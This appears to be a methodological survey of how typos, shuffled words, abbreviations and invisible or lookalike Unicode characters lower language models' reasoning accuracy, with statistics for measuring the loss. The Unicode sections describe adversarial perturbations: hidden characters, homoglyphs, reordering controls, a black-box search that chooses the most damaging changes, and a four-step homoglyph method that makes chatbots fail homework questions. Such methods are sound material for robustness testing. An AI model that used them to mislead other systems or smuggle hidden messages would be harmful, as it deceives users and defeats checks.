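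A typo sometimes produces another real word. On an English keyboard f is next to g, so "gives 5" can become "fives 5", which looks like another number. Swapping two letters turns "does" into "dose". A spellchecker that only looks words up in a dictionary would miss both. Tran tested a related error by exchanging easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", in the questions of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science problems. Around fifty of each model's answers changed, but its average accuracy hardly moved because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

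Results for typos also depend on the model and the test. *LANTERN* (2026), for instance, reports no clear trend on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Zhuo and colleagues, who worked with programming and mathematics, think models resist character changes partly by cleaning up the text internally, but have not traced this to particular components.

The damage from typos also depends on the language. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) compares eight languages and finds English among the least affected in all three model families it tests. German and French also held up fairly well, while Arabic, Hindi and Bengali tended to lose more. Russian did badly despite the large amount of Russian text available for training, with a relative drop of 11.9% for Google's Gemma models. Testing only in English may therefore overstate how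 well a model handles typos in other languages.

Real misspellings may be more harmful than random ones. Moradi and Samwald found that replacing words with common misspellings from a Wikipedia list did more damage than any other character-level change, in all four models and all five tasks. BERT's score for sorting questions fell to 58.4, compared with 76 to 79 under the other changes. However, their method replaces every word that has a misspelling on the list, and one of their printed examples contains two misspellings, so the tests may not have made equal numbers of changes. The models also date from 2018 and 2019, and current models have probably been trained on far more misspelled text.

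### Shuffling words and shuffling letters

Shuffling the inner letters of each word affects a reasoning problem very differently from shuffling the words themselves, because every word stays in its place. In the apple problem, it can't change "has", "and", "to", "Tom" or "How", which have at most one inner letter, and a well-written program leaves numbers alone. The other nine words change, but the text still shows that Lena has 12 and gives 5.

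Shuffling words, by contrast, changes their order but keeps each word's spelling and most of its usual tokens, so fragmentation can't explain much of the damage. Shuffling removes the information about who has 12 apples and who gives 5.

A second problem with the same 16 words shows how much information disappears: "Tom has 12 apples and gives 5 to Lena. How many apples does Lena have left?" Call the original problem $A$ and this one $B$. If a program ignores punctuation and makes every order of the words equally likely, then for any jumbled text $j$

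$$P(j \mid A) = P(j \mid B).$$

The jumble is equally likely to come from either problem, so it contains no evidence about which one the tester started with. The answer to $A$ is 7. The answer to $B$ is 5 if Lena had no apples before, and otherwise nobody can work it out. A model that replies 7 has guessed well from how such problems usually go, but a different answer isn't necessarily a sign of bad reasoning.

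Punctuation can reveal the original word order. If the program splits the text at spaces, "Tom." keeps its full stop, which shows that Tom came at the end of the first sentence. Removing the punctuation before shuffling makes the test harder, so researchers should report which version they used.

Moradi and Samwald use a milder rule, which selects a run of $M$ consecutive words and changes their order. In their example, "the most common eye color" becomes "the common most color eye". The effect depends heavily on $M$. Swapping two neighbouring words in the apple problem gives something like "Lena 12 has apples", which is clumsy but clear. With a run of five words, "12 apples and gives 5" can become "5 apples and gives 12", so that Lena gives away more apples than she has.

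With this rule, BERT's score for sorting questions fell from 90.4 to 74.5. The score for XLNet, which learned to predict words in many different orders, fell only from 92.0 to 83.1. It is hard to know how much of these drops came from weaknesses in the models, because Moradi and Samwald did not check the reordered texts before scoring. They expected the meaning to survive, but in their later study with human readers they put word order among the changes that may alter or destroy the meaning.

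By contrast, two NL-Augmenter functions tagged "word-order" lowered the 2021 classifiers' scores by no more than 2 points on average. Those classifiers judged things like whether a film review was positive, which often depends on which words appear and not on their order, so the result doesn't show how shuffling words would affect arithmetic.

Some reorderings keep the meaning. NL-Augmenter has a function that moves whole phrases, so that "with his wife at 5 pm" becomes "at 5 pm with his wife". Another replaces pronouns with the names they refer to, then reorders the sentences. Putting the question before the facts in the apple problem would leave the answer at 7. For a test of reasoning, moving phrases or sentences is much better than scattering words, because a wrong answer is then evidence about the model.

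Recent evidence suggests that rearranging text lowers accuracy only slightly if the meaning survives. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) covers 23 language models and MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Changes to sentence structure that kept the meaning lowered accuracy by 1.64 percentage points on average, compared with 7.72 points for vocabulary changes. A much larger loss from shuffled words would be a reason to check whether the questions kept their meaning before blaming the models.

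Reversal is a special case of reordering. NL-Augmenter includes simple ciphers that a person can supposedly decode quickly, such as reversing the word order, the letters of each word or the whole text, and doubling every character. Most of these can change numbers. If a problem subtracts 5 from 12, reversing each word turns "12" into "21", and a reader who decodes the words but not the number gets 16 instead of 7. Doubling every character turns 12 and 5 into 1122 and 55. The reader can recover the original numbers only by knowing that the rule applies to digits too, so the tester should either leave numbers unchanged or explain the rule in the prompt.

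### Abbreviations

Abbreviation insertion replaces any words or phrases that appear in a fixed list. For example, the list might replace "was" with "wuz" and "be" with "b". Neither word occurs in the apple problem, so a function with only those entries would return it unchanged. The version in the table at the start uses a list that also covers "and", "to", "does" and "have". It changes four words, and one of the changes adds a misleading number by turning "gives 5 to Tom" into "gives 5 2 Tom".

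How much of the text the list covers has a direct effect on the result. Suppose that the list changes a share $c$ of the questions and that the model's answers to the unchanged ones stay the same. Then

$$\text{loss over all questions} = c \times \text{loss over changed questions}.$$

If a list affects a fifth of the questions and the model loses 10 points on those, the overall loss is 2 points. Dhole and colleagues publish the share of changed texts next to each score, which makes the scores easier to interpret. One function altered only 1% of a set of film-review sentences, so its lack of effect on accuracy is almost no evidence of the model's robustness. Testers should report both the share of questions changed and the loss on those questions.

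NL-Augmenter has several functions of this kind, each with its own list:

- One takes its entries from an online slang dictionary and changes "homework" to "hwk".
- One replaces phrases with acronyms from a Wikipedia list, which the contributors filtered only roughly.
- One shortens the names of months and weekdays, or writes them out.
- One uses business abbreviations and works in both directions, so that "send this file asap to human resources" becomes "send this file as soon as possible to HR".

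The last example shortens one phrase and lengthens another in the same sentence. If accuracy falls, the tester can't tell which edit was responsible.

The effect on tokens varies by abbreviation. "HR" is common and shorter than "human resources", so the model may receive fewer tokens. "Hwk" is rare and probably splits into several tokens. Two abbreviation lists that change the same number of words can therefore fragment the text by very different amounts.

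Short forms can also have several meanings. NL-Augmenter's documentation gives the example of MH, which can stand for County Meath in Ireland or the Indian state of Maharashtra. Before abbreviating words in a reasoning problem, the tester should rule out any short forms that look like numbers, units or variables. These include "2" for "to", "4" for "for", and "b" for "be" if the problem has a variable called b.

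Tran offers a way to shorten words without a list, by dropping some of the vowels. With all the vowels dropped, the apple problem would begin "Ln hs 12 ppls nd gvs 5 t Tm". This changes nearly every word and leaves the numbers alone, but "Tm" could be Tom or Tim. It also looks less like ordinary writing than "hav" or "asap".

*Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* inserts slang such as "lol", "rofl" and "IMO", as in "What is the capital of France rofl?" This keeps every original word, so it is much less likely to spoil a question than replacing words is.

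It is best to take the list from real messages, because a list made up for the test may contain forms that hardly anyone uses.

Anyone who combines abbreviations with other changes should also record the order, because it can affect the result. In a simpler example from Tran's program, capitalising each word of "hello world" and then joining them gives "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives a different result. If leetspeak is applied first in the apple problem, "to" becomes "70" and no longer matches the abbreviation list.

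### Checking that the answer survives

A broken question counts as a model failure unless someone removes it. Let $A$ be the model's accuracy on the original questions, $b$ the share of questions that a change has broken, and $g$ the share of broken questions on which the model still happens to give the old answer. If the broken questions are otherwise typical, even a model that copes perfectly with the change will appear to lose

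$$b(A-g).$$

With $A = 95\%$, $b = 6\%$ and $g = 0$, the false loss is 5.7 points, which is large enough to matter when comparing two models.

The figure of 6% is realistic. Moradi and Samwald asked 20 people to judge changes that should be safe, including all their character-level edits, with one to three changes in each text. On average, they judged 94% of the texts understandable and unchanged in meaning. For a riskier group of changes (deleted words, synonyms, negation and word order), only 39% of the texts still made sense and fitted the original answer. Another 12% made sense but needed a different answer, and 49% had lost their meaning. The published averages don't separate word order from the other three, so the share of texts that lost their meaning through shuffling alone could be higher or lower.

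The participants saw the original next to each changed text, which made damaged sentences easier to understand, so their judgements may be generous. For a reasoning test, it is better to give people only the changed problem and ask them to solve it. If a careful reader gets 7 from the altered apple problem, the changes have preserved the answer. If readers disagree or ask what "70" refers to, the item needs repair or removal.

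A program can do part of the checking first by comparing the numbers in the two texts. The original has 12 and 5. The leetspeak version adds 70, the abbreviated version adds 2, and a bad swap replaces 12 with 21, so all three would fail. The program should also look for number words, or it will miss "fives". This check is quick but can't prove that an item is sound, because "Tom has 12 apples and gives 5 to Lena" has the right numbers in the right order and still changes the answer.

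A language model can help compare the meaning of texts, provided that the tester checks its judgement. Tran also measured how much each edit changed the text, because an edit that changes nothing will always preserve the meaning. As a further check, he included edits that alter the content. The judging model rated only 15% of those as equivalent, compared with an average of 67% for the edits that should be harmless.

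Human checkers need a similar control. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) contains a prompt that instructs a model to replace exactly one word in a programming problem so that the problem looks much the same but a correct solution no longer passes the same tests. The apple problem can be changed in the same way. If Lena "promises" 5 apples to Tom, she still has 12. Mixing a few such items in with the others shows whether the checkers are reading closely or assuming that every problem has kept its answer.

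Moradi and Samwald needed about a minute to check each text by hand. At that speed, checking 500 questions under five kinds of change would take nearly 42 hours. A random sample is enough for the safer changes. If a check of 300 items finds no broken ones, the true share of broken items is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For word shuffling and other high-risk changes, someone should check every item.

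Moradi and Samwald corrected the answer when a changed text had a clear new one, and excluded the text when it did not. Correcting the answer is reasonable for testing whether a model notices a change of meaning. It is less suitable for measuring accuracy loss, because a problem changed to say 21 apples is a different problem. To measure accuracy loss, the tester should drop the item from both the original and the changed set, so that the two scores cover the same questions.

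## Applying invisible and lookalike characters

A program displays text by applying any formatting codes and drawing the other characters from a font. A tokenizer instead processes the character codes, including those with no visible shape.

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) put 1,000 invisible characters in the paper's title as a demonstration. When they translated "paypal" into Russian, Google Translate correctly returned "PayPal", but when they typed the Cyrillic letter а instead of the Latin a, it returned the Russian word for "father".

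### The four classes

Boucher and colleagues sort these changes into four classes. The table shows each class applied to the apple problem, in which Lena has 12 apples and gives away 5.

| Class | What the text contains | What the screen shows | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | app, a zero-width space, les | apples | pieces of the word with something extra between them |
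| Lookalike character | Cyrillic а, then pples | apples | rarer tokens in place of the usual one |
| Reordering control | 21 between two text-direction codes | 12 | 21 and the two codes |
| Deletion control | 1, 7, a backspace, 2 | 12 | 1, 7, the backspace and 2 |

An invisible character adds to the model's input, and if it is inside a word, it also splits the word. Boucher and colleagues describe models that turn any unfamiliar character into a single "unknown" token. Many newer tokenizers break such characters into bytes instead. UTF-8 uses up to four bytes per character, so one hidden character may add several tokens.

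The Unicode Consortium publishes two lists of lookalike characters. According to *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), one contains characters that fonts should draw with the same shape, and the other contains characters that people often confuse although fonts may draw them differently. A tester who wants an invisible change should start with the first list. Eger and colleagues point out that swapping similar-looking characters takes no knowledge of a language beyond its letters, so the same code works on almost any text.

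Reordering controls exist so that documents can mix right-to-left scripts, such as Hebrew and Arabic, with English. In an example from Boucher and colleagues, the screen shows "Send money to account 1234" but the stored text contains 4321. The translation system they tested put 4321 in its French output. In the apple problem, a reader would see 12 apples and answer 7, while a model that read the stored 21 would answer 16. The model's answer is wrong for the user but its reasoning is sound, so a tester should record it separately from ordinary arithmetic mistakes.

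A deletion control such as a backspace makes the display erase a character that the text still contains. If the program showing the apple problem ignores the backspace, the reader sees 172 apples, so the change is visible and alters the answer.

In the tests by Boucher and colleagues, one change takes one character if it is a hidden character or a lookalike, two if it is a deletion, and ten if it is a reordering. Five changes can therefore take anywhere from 5 to 50 characters.

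TextAttack includes ready-made versions of all four classes. It also uses the search method of Boucher and colleagues, which needs only the model's output. In their experiments, the method began with 32 random candidates, then combined and altered them for up to ten rounds, keeping whichever did more harm.

Boucher and colleagues ran this search on eight systems that translated text, detected abuse or did other language tasks. One change often reduced performance significantly, and three made most of the systems useless. Lookalikes, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's abuse detector by up to 75%, but invisible characters had no effect on it or on two other models. Boucher and colleagues suspect that these models' tokenizers ignored the invisible characters or that their training data had contained them.

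They also compared their four classes with five earlier attacks that make visible changes, using a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. With ten changes allowed, the invisible attacks succeeded about as often as the visible ones. An attacker can add more invisible changes without altering how the text looks, which is an advantage when a person will see it. The systems tested date from 2021 or earlier, and none had to solve a problem in several steps.

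### Invisible characters in maths problems

The best evidence on reasoning comes from the paper about exam questions, which Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) have since expanded and retitled *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*. The new version, a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers typos and shuffled letters as well as invisible characters. It keeps the exam scheme but says the scheme is not "a foolproof barrier".

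Zhuo and colleagues insert one, two or three variation selectors after every visible character, including spaces, choosing them at random from the 256 that exist. The apple problem has 75 visible characters, so one selector after each adds 75 codes and three add 225, but its two sentences look the same on screen. Invisible characters can also carry hidden messages for a model to read, which is a separate security problem from noise that interferes with the visible text.

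The table shows the share of GSM8K problems each model solved. "Thinking" means the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

| Model | Original | One per character | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
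| Qwen3-30B, not thinking | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

These models score within 3 points of one another on the original problems, but with three selectors per character, the gap between the best and the worst is almost 70 points. A model's score on clean text therefore barely predicts its score on text with invisible characters.

Part of the gap between model families may come from the language of the instructions, which Zhuo and colleagues gave in Chinese to DeepSeek and Qwen and in English to Llama. They say that larger models are consistently more robust, but with one selector per character, Qwen3-8B solved 18.8% of the problems and the larger Qwen3-14B solved 11.7%. All of these models came out in 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

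### Why the invisible characters do damage

Zhuo and colleagues gave the models clean problems encoded as one token per character, to separate the effect of splitting words from that of the inserted tokens.

| Model | Normal tokens | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% |

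Splitting alone lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 2.6 points. Adding one selector after each character lowered it by about 42 points, to 53.6%. Most of the damage to this model must therefore come from the inserted characters or from their combination with the splitting. Splitting does more damage to very small models, and on its own it eliminated more than half of Qwen3-0.6B's correct answers.

Zhuo and colleagues also cut each word in two at a random point and tokenized the halves separately, often producing pieces that don't match any natural part of the word. Qwen3-30B's score dropped only from 94.1% to 93.5%. These two controls suggest that the number of extra tokens is not a reliable measure of harm, because a large model can often put a clean word back together from unfamiliar pieces.

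Inserting varied characters does far more damage than repeating one. Qwen3-30B solved 67.1% of the problems when every inserted character was the same selector, but only 2.2% when the program drew from all 256. Zhuo and colleagues don't specify how many selectors followed each character in this comparison, though 2.2% fits only their results for three. They attribute the difference to repetition, which forms a pattern the model can learn to ignore. A test that repeats one zero-width character throughout may therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

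The damage also grows with the length of the text. Zhuo and colleagues put an irrelevant story about an arcade game in front of each problem and added selectors to the story as well. With one selector per character, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell from 43.4% without a story to 37.0% with a story of about 50 words and 5.2% with one of about 200 words. Without selectors, the longest story lowered its accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. GSM8K's school maths problems are short, so results on them probably understate the damage to a long document.

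A warning in the prompt helps if the text doesn't contain too many invisible characters. Zhuo and colleagues told Qwen3-30B that the text contained meaningless invisible characters and that it should remove them. With one selector per character, this raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and a worked example raised it to 78.8%. Llama-3.1-70B gained only 6 points from the warning but about 41 from the example, reaching 50.8%. With three selectors per character, Qwen3-30B reached only 8.5% even with the example. Anyone reporting a test should state whether the prompt mentioned the perturbation, because a user who pastes in such a text won't know to mention it.

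### Visible noise against invisible noise

When Zhuo and colleagues replaced the selectors with the letter A, putting one A after each character reduced Qwen3-30B's score to 3.2%, far below its score with a single repeated selector. Two As did less damage than one, because the tokenizer often merged a single A with its neighbours.

Zhuo and colleagues' conclusion that visible noise does more damage than invisible noise is too broad. Apart from the dip caused by merging, they describe the damage from the letter A as comparable to that from one repeated selector, and a random mixture of selectors does much more harm than one repeated selector. The letter A and a selector also differ in more than visibility. A model can ignore every selector without losing anything from an English sentence, but it can't ignore every A, because A occurs in ordinary words.

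Their shuffling test scrambled all the letters in every word of three letters or more, which makes a text very hard for people to read. DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 90.4% of the problems, compared with 70.6% with three invisible selectors per character. With a combination of four typos in each word, however, it solved only 16.0%. Qwen3-30B without thinking scored 40.7% after shuffling and 2.6% with three selectors. An obvious change can therefore do more or less harm than an invisible one, and a tester can't predict which from visibility alone.

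This makes sense if the model receives only text, because its input contains no information about whether a character would be visible on a screen. The effect depends on how many characters change, how much they vary, how the tokenizer groups them, and whether the model can still recover the original words. Shuffling keeps all the letters of a word, while typos remove or replace some letters that filtering can't restore.

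Qwen3-30B wrote out a corrected problem in almost every response to moderate shuffling, but in only about two thirds of its responses to text with one variation selector per character. This may simply be because its training data contained many corrected misspellings and very few examples of someone removing variation selectors. Zhuo and colleagues suggest instead that the model treated the invisible noise as less in need of correction because the text looks normal to a human reader, but they seem to overlook that the model had no access to how the text looked.

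### Lookalike digits in homework problems

In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (May 2026), Alexander, Juneja and colleagues used lookalikes to stop students from pasting their homework into a chatbot. They started with 164 questions from 12 assignments in discrete mathematics, which covers logic, proofs and counting. They removed questions with diagrams or other images and tried the remaining 69 on ChatGPT and Gemini.

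Many of the questions came from a popular textbook, and the chatbots could answer them even when lookalikes replaced nearly every character and people struggled to read the result. The chatbots also restored missing words, such as "rational" when Alexander and colleagues deleted it from a question about "a nonzero rational number". The researchers suspect that the models had memorised the questions.

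They turned this habit against the models in four steps:

1. Find a part of the question that the model tends to restore to its textbook form.
2. Reword the question, if necessary, so that this part contains a number or symbol that differs from the textbook. For instance, "the product of x and y" becomes "the product of 7x and y".
3. Ask the model to identify various lookalikes of that number, and choose one that people can read but the model can't recognise.
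4. Put the lookalike in the question.

Alexander and colleagues report that the method worked on all the questions. It took an average of 1.54 attempts with ChatGPT (maximum 5) and 1.67 with Gemini (maximum 12). It replaced an average of about 3 characters for both chatbots, with a range of 0 to 10.

The zero means that at least one question counted as a success without any lookalike in it. The model may have failed on the rewording alone. Alexander and colleagues give no scores for the reworded questions in ordinary characters, so readers can't tell how much of the failure came from the lookalikes. They also don't give the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which makes the test hard to repeat. Because they kept trying until a model failed, their results show that a determined teacher can usually find a change that works, but not how much accuracy a model would lose to lookalikes chosen at random.

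Their examples also show that the answers are hard to mark. In one puzzle, someone has a full 8-gallon jug of water and two empty jugs that hold 5 and 3 gallons, and has to measure out 4 gallons. Alexander and colleagues replaced the 8 with a lookalike of 6, and Gemini still started with 8 gallons. The task is also possible with 6 gallons. Filling the 5-gallon jug leaves 1 gallon in the first jug, and filling the 3-gallon jug from the 5-gallon one and pouring it back into the first makes 4. So "Yes, it can be done" is correct for both versions, and only the steps are wrong. The product in the question about 7x is also irrational with or without the 7. A tester who marked only the final verdict would give the model full credit in both cases.

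Other examples do change the answer. One question asks for a formula for the sum

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{8}+\cdots+\frac{1}{2^n},$$

which is $1-1/2^n$. After Alexander and colleagues replaced the first 1 with a lookalike of 7, a reader would see 7/2 at the start and get $4-1/2^n$. ChatGPT remarked that some symbols hadn't displayed properly, then solved the textbook version anyway. A student who read the reply would have had a clear hint that something was wrong with the question. When the researchers replaced all four 1s, ChatGPT took the lookalikes for π and carried this through the calculation correctly. More lookalikes did less damage here, because the model could treat them as one unknown constant.

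These examples suggest that testers should score lookalikes in words and numbers separately. The rest of a sentence usually makes it clear that "аpples" means apples, even though its first letter is a lookalike, but it can't show whether Lena started with 12 apples or 17. Alexander and colleagues also found that replacing a digit had no effect if the digit was only a symbol, such as the 0 and 1 in a question about strings of characters, so a tester should check that the calculation uses the number.

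### Display and copying failures

An invisible or lookalike character can fail to reach the model, in which case it has no effect, and it can be exposed if the reader's software doesn't display it as intended.

These attacks can fail when someone copies the text. Most systems leave out deleted text when someone copies from the screen, so Boucher and colleagues say that a deletion attack usually requires sending the codes directly to the model. Some PDF viewers also remove invisible characters. A student could also retype an exam question or upload a photograph of it, which would give the chatbot the visible text without the hidden codes.

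Text messages preserve these characters more reliably. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that, in a test, invisible characters and lookalikes survived delivery by SMS and its newer replacement, RCS. The altered messages looked the same on Android phones and iPhones. The study's invisible attacks use only these two classes of characters.

A font can lack a shape for a rare lookalike. It can also give a visible shape to a normally invisible character, although common fonts rarely do this. Reordering controls don't depend on the font, but programs handle some sequences of codes differently, so a reordered number that looks right in one program could appear reversed in another.

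Screen readers, which turn text into speech for blind users, work from the character codes as well. Depending on the program, they may read a word with hidden characters normally, in pieces or letter by letter, and they may give a lookalike the name or sound of a foreign letter. This could make the exam harder for blind candidates, even though the question looks normal on screen. Anyone using the scheme in a real exam should test it with screen readers beforehand and keep a clean copy of the questions for candidates who need one.

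Searching can fail too. Boucher and colleagues found that a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, while the same phrase with 250 invisible characters added returned none. Google may have changed this since 2021, but a simple search within a document can fail in the same way because it compares character codes.

A tester can catch most of these failures with a few checks:

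- Save the exact text that goes to the model and count its codes. The apple problem should have 150 with one selector after each visible character. If it has 75, something has removed them.
- Compare the number of input tokens with the number for the clean text. If the service reports the same number for both, it has probably cleaned the input or its tokenizer ignores the added characters, and an unchanged accuracy score then says nothing about the model's reasoning.
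- Take screenshots of both versions in the program that readers will use and compare them pixel by pixel.
- Copy the text from that program and inspect the copy, if the test assumes that people will paste it. The website of Boucher and colleagues has a tool that checks a pasted text for such characters.

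## Measuring the loss in reasoning accuracy

Accuracy loss is a model's accuracy on a set of questions minus its accuracy on the same questions after perturbation. The questions must be the same because a drop caused by harder questions would look like damage from the perturbation.

### How to run the test

1. Choose the questions and remove any that the perturbation makes unanswerable.
2. Run the model on the clean questions twice. Many models pick their words partly at random, so some answers will differ between the two runs without any perturbation.
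3. Perturb the questions at several rates, such as 5, 10, 20 and 30% of words.
4. Repeat each rate with at least three random seeds, so that the result doesn't depend on which letters happened to change.
5. Add a control of equal length by inserting neutral words into the clean questions until they have as many tokens as the perturbed ones. If accuracy falls as much on the control, the extra length may explain the loss.
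6. Keep the prompt, the model settings and the marking program the same throughout. Count a reply with no readable answer as wrong, and report how many there were.

Suppose there are $n$ questions. Let $b$ be the number that the model gets right when clean and wrong when perturbed, and $c$ the number that go the other way. Then

$$\text{loss}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{flip share}=\frac{b+c}{n}.$$

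The flip share is worth reporting because gains can hide losses, as they did in Tran's test with confused words such as "their" and "there". An approximate 95% interval for the loss is

$$\text{loss}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Results from perturbed versions of the same question are not independent, and treating them as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. With several seeds, the tester should first average the results for each question, then bootstrap the interval by drawing $n$ questions at random with replacement, recalculating the loss, and repeating this a few thousand times. The interval to report is the range that holds the middle 95% of the recalculated losses.

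### A worked example

Imagine that a tester swaps letters in 10% of the words of 200 arithmetic problems and gets these results:

| | Right when perturbed | Wrong when perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Right when clean | 156 | 24 |
| Wrong when clean | 6 | 14 |

The model solves 180 clean problems (90%) and 162 perturbed ones (81%), a loss of 9 points. Thirty answers (15%) changed between correct and incorrect. The formula gives an interval of 3.8 to 14.2 points for the loss. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would widen it to 2.2 to 15.8 points.

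If four answers flip in each direction on the second clean run, about 8 of the 30 flips may be random. If the model scores 88% on the equal-length control, the typos lower accuracy by 7 points more than the added length does.

With the same proportions, the margin would be about 7 points either way for 100 questions and about 2 points for 1,000. Many published comparisons of expensive models use only 100 questions per benchmark, which is too few to detect a small loss.

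### Typos on four reasoning benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues followed most of this procedure. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks and used three seeds. They also set the models to always choose the most likely next token, which removes most of the randomness. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, PIQA of everyday physical problems with two possible solutions each, HellaSwag of short texts with four possible continuations each, and GSM8K of the school maths problems described earlier.

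The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved by the four open models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Model | Clean | Filler words, 10% | Keyboard slips, 10% | Letter swaps, 10% | Keyboard slips, 30% | Letter swaps, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5 | 84.0 | 70.6 | 56.9 | 19.1 | 16.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 | 80.2 | 72.9 | 58.6 | 35.1 | 17.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8 | 70.9 | 51.8 | 42.0 | 16.0 | 7.1 |
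| Mistral-7B | 39.7 | 37.8 | 27.6 | 20.1 | 6.2 | 3.5 |

Filler words barely reduced accuracy at any rate tested. Letter swaps lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy to 69.2% even at a rate of 5%. Scores typically varied by less than one point between seeds, so chance can't explain a loss this large.

The choice between absolute and relative loss affects which model looks most robust. With letter swaps at 10%, Mistral-7B lost the fewest points (19.6), but that was half of its correct answers. Qwen3.5-9B lost 27.6 points, a third of its correct answers. A weak model has fewer points to lose, so a report should give both figures or at least the clean score.

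Zhu and colleagues conclude that multi-step maths is the most vulnerable task. Their results support this for letter swaps at 10%, which lowered the four models' accuracy by an average of 24 points on GSM8K and 16 on PIQA, but not for keyboard slips at the same rate, which lowered it by 13 points on GSM8K and 16 on PIQA. The comparison must also account for guessing, which scores about 50% on PIQA and close to zero on GSM8K. Keyboard slips at 10% reduced Gemma-2-9B's PIQA accuracy from 84.3% to 67.3%, halving its lead over guessing, but reduced its number of correct answers on GSM8K by only about a tenth. At 30%, all four models scored roughly 50% on PIQA and couldn't fall much further.

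Other evidence suggests that reasoning suffers more than classification. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, a 70% typo rate lowered Qwen models' scores on translated school maths problems from about 40 to 27, but scores fell little on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5.4

Zhu and colleagues tested the two OpenAI models on 100 questions per benchmark at a rate of 10%. They ran GPT-5.4 with and without its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. The losses below are in percentage points.

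| Model | Average loss, keyboard slips | Average loss, letter swaps | GSM8K loss, keyboard slips | GSM8K loss, letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, thinking off | 9.3 | 5.0 | 4 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking on | 14.7 | 8.7 | 9 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4 | 18 |

Thinking barely changed GPT-5.4's average accuracy on clean questions (90.5% with it, 90.8% without), but typos lowered accuracy more when thinking was on. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps instead of correcting it.

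The evidence for this is thin. Under keyboard slips, most of the gap comes from HellaSwag, where the model lost 23 points with thinking on and 6 with it off. On PIQA, it lost 8 points with thinking on and 16 with it off. The published results for these runs don't include confidence intervals or counts of answers that flipped between right and wrong. If 3% of the answers went from wrong to right in each mode, and the two modes' results were independent, the 5.4-point gap in average loss would have a margin of error of about 5.6 points either way. Scores on 100 questions can also be noisy. For example, when GPT-4o had to answer GSM8K problems without written reasoning, keyboard slips appeared to raise its score from 42 to 50%.

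Zhu and colleagues also describe 14.7 points as the largest keyboard loss of any model they tested, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 14.6 on ten times as many questions. It is safer to conclude only that thinking didn't protect GPT-5.4 from typos. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) similarly finds little relation between reasoning ability and robustness to noise in AI agents that use tools. It suggests that reasoning models, trained on carefully cleaned data, tend to invent explanations that make the noise seem sensible.

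### From fragments to wrong answers

Zhu and colleagues explain the losses in three steps, which they call attention diversion.

First, a typo fragments a word, so the model receives rare pieces in place of a familiar token.

Second, the pieces draw the model's attention. As a model processes each token, it assigns weights, called attention, that set how much each token it has received contributes to the next stage. With letter swaps in 30% of words, damaged tokens received 53% of all attention in Qwen3.5-9B and 17% in Llama-3.1-8B. Filler words never received more than 2.5%. In one maths problem, keyboard slips raised the number of tokens from 48 to 63, and the fragments received 67% of the attention in the layers examined. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 14 to the clean problem but answered 4 to the damaged version, a number copied from the text.

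Third, the damage to the tokens and the damage to attention depend on each other. To test this, Zhu and colleagues ran 100 GSM8K problems with letter swaps through each open model and replaced parts of its internal calculation with values from the clean version. They restored the clean attention, the clean token content (the numbers that represent each token inside the model), or both. They then calculated how much of the loss each change recovered:

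$$\text{recovery}=\frac{A_{\text{restored}}-A_{\text{perturbed}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{perturbed}}},$$

where $A$ is accuracy. A negative value means that the change made matters worse.

| What they restored | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
| Token content only | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

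Clean attention alone lowered accuracy, presumably because the model then attended to the right place in the problem but the tokens there were wrong. For Gemma, each change alone lowered accuracy, but the two together recovered 45% of the loss. Qwen's percentages are unreliable because it lost only 14 problems to letter swaps in this test, so each problem counts for 7% of the loss.

The experiment has a weakness as evidence about attention, because restoring both parts nearly gives the model the clean problem, so some recovery was almost certain. For Llama, restoring the content alone produced most of the recovery.

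The amount of diverted attention also predicts the loss in accuracy poorly. Zhu and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to maths problems, then swapped letters in either the relevant part or the irrelevant part. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points (95% interval 14.5 to 28.0) when the swaps were in the relevant part and by 2.5 points (−1.2 to 6.2) when they were in the irrelevant part, though attention shifted to the fragments of the altered words in both cases. The loss seems to depend on whether the model can work out the damaged information from the rest of the text.

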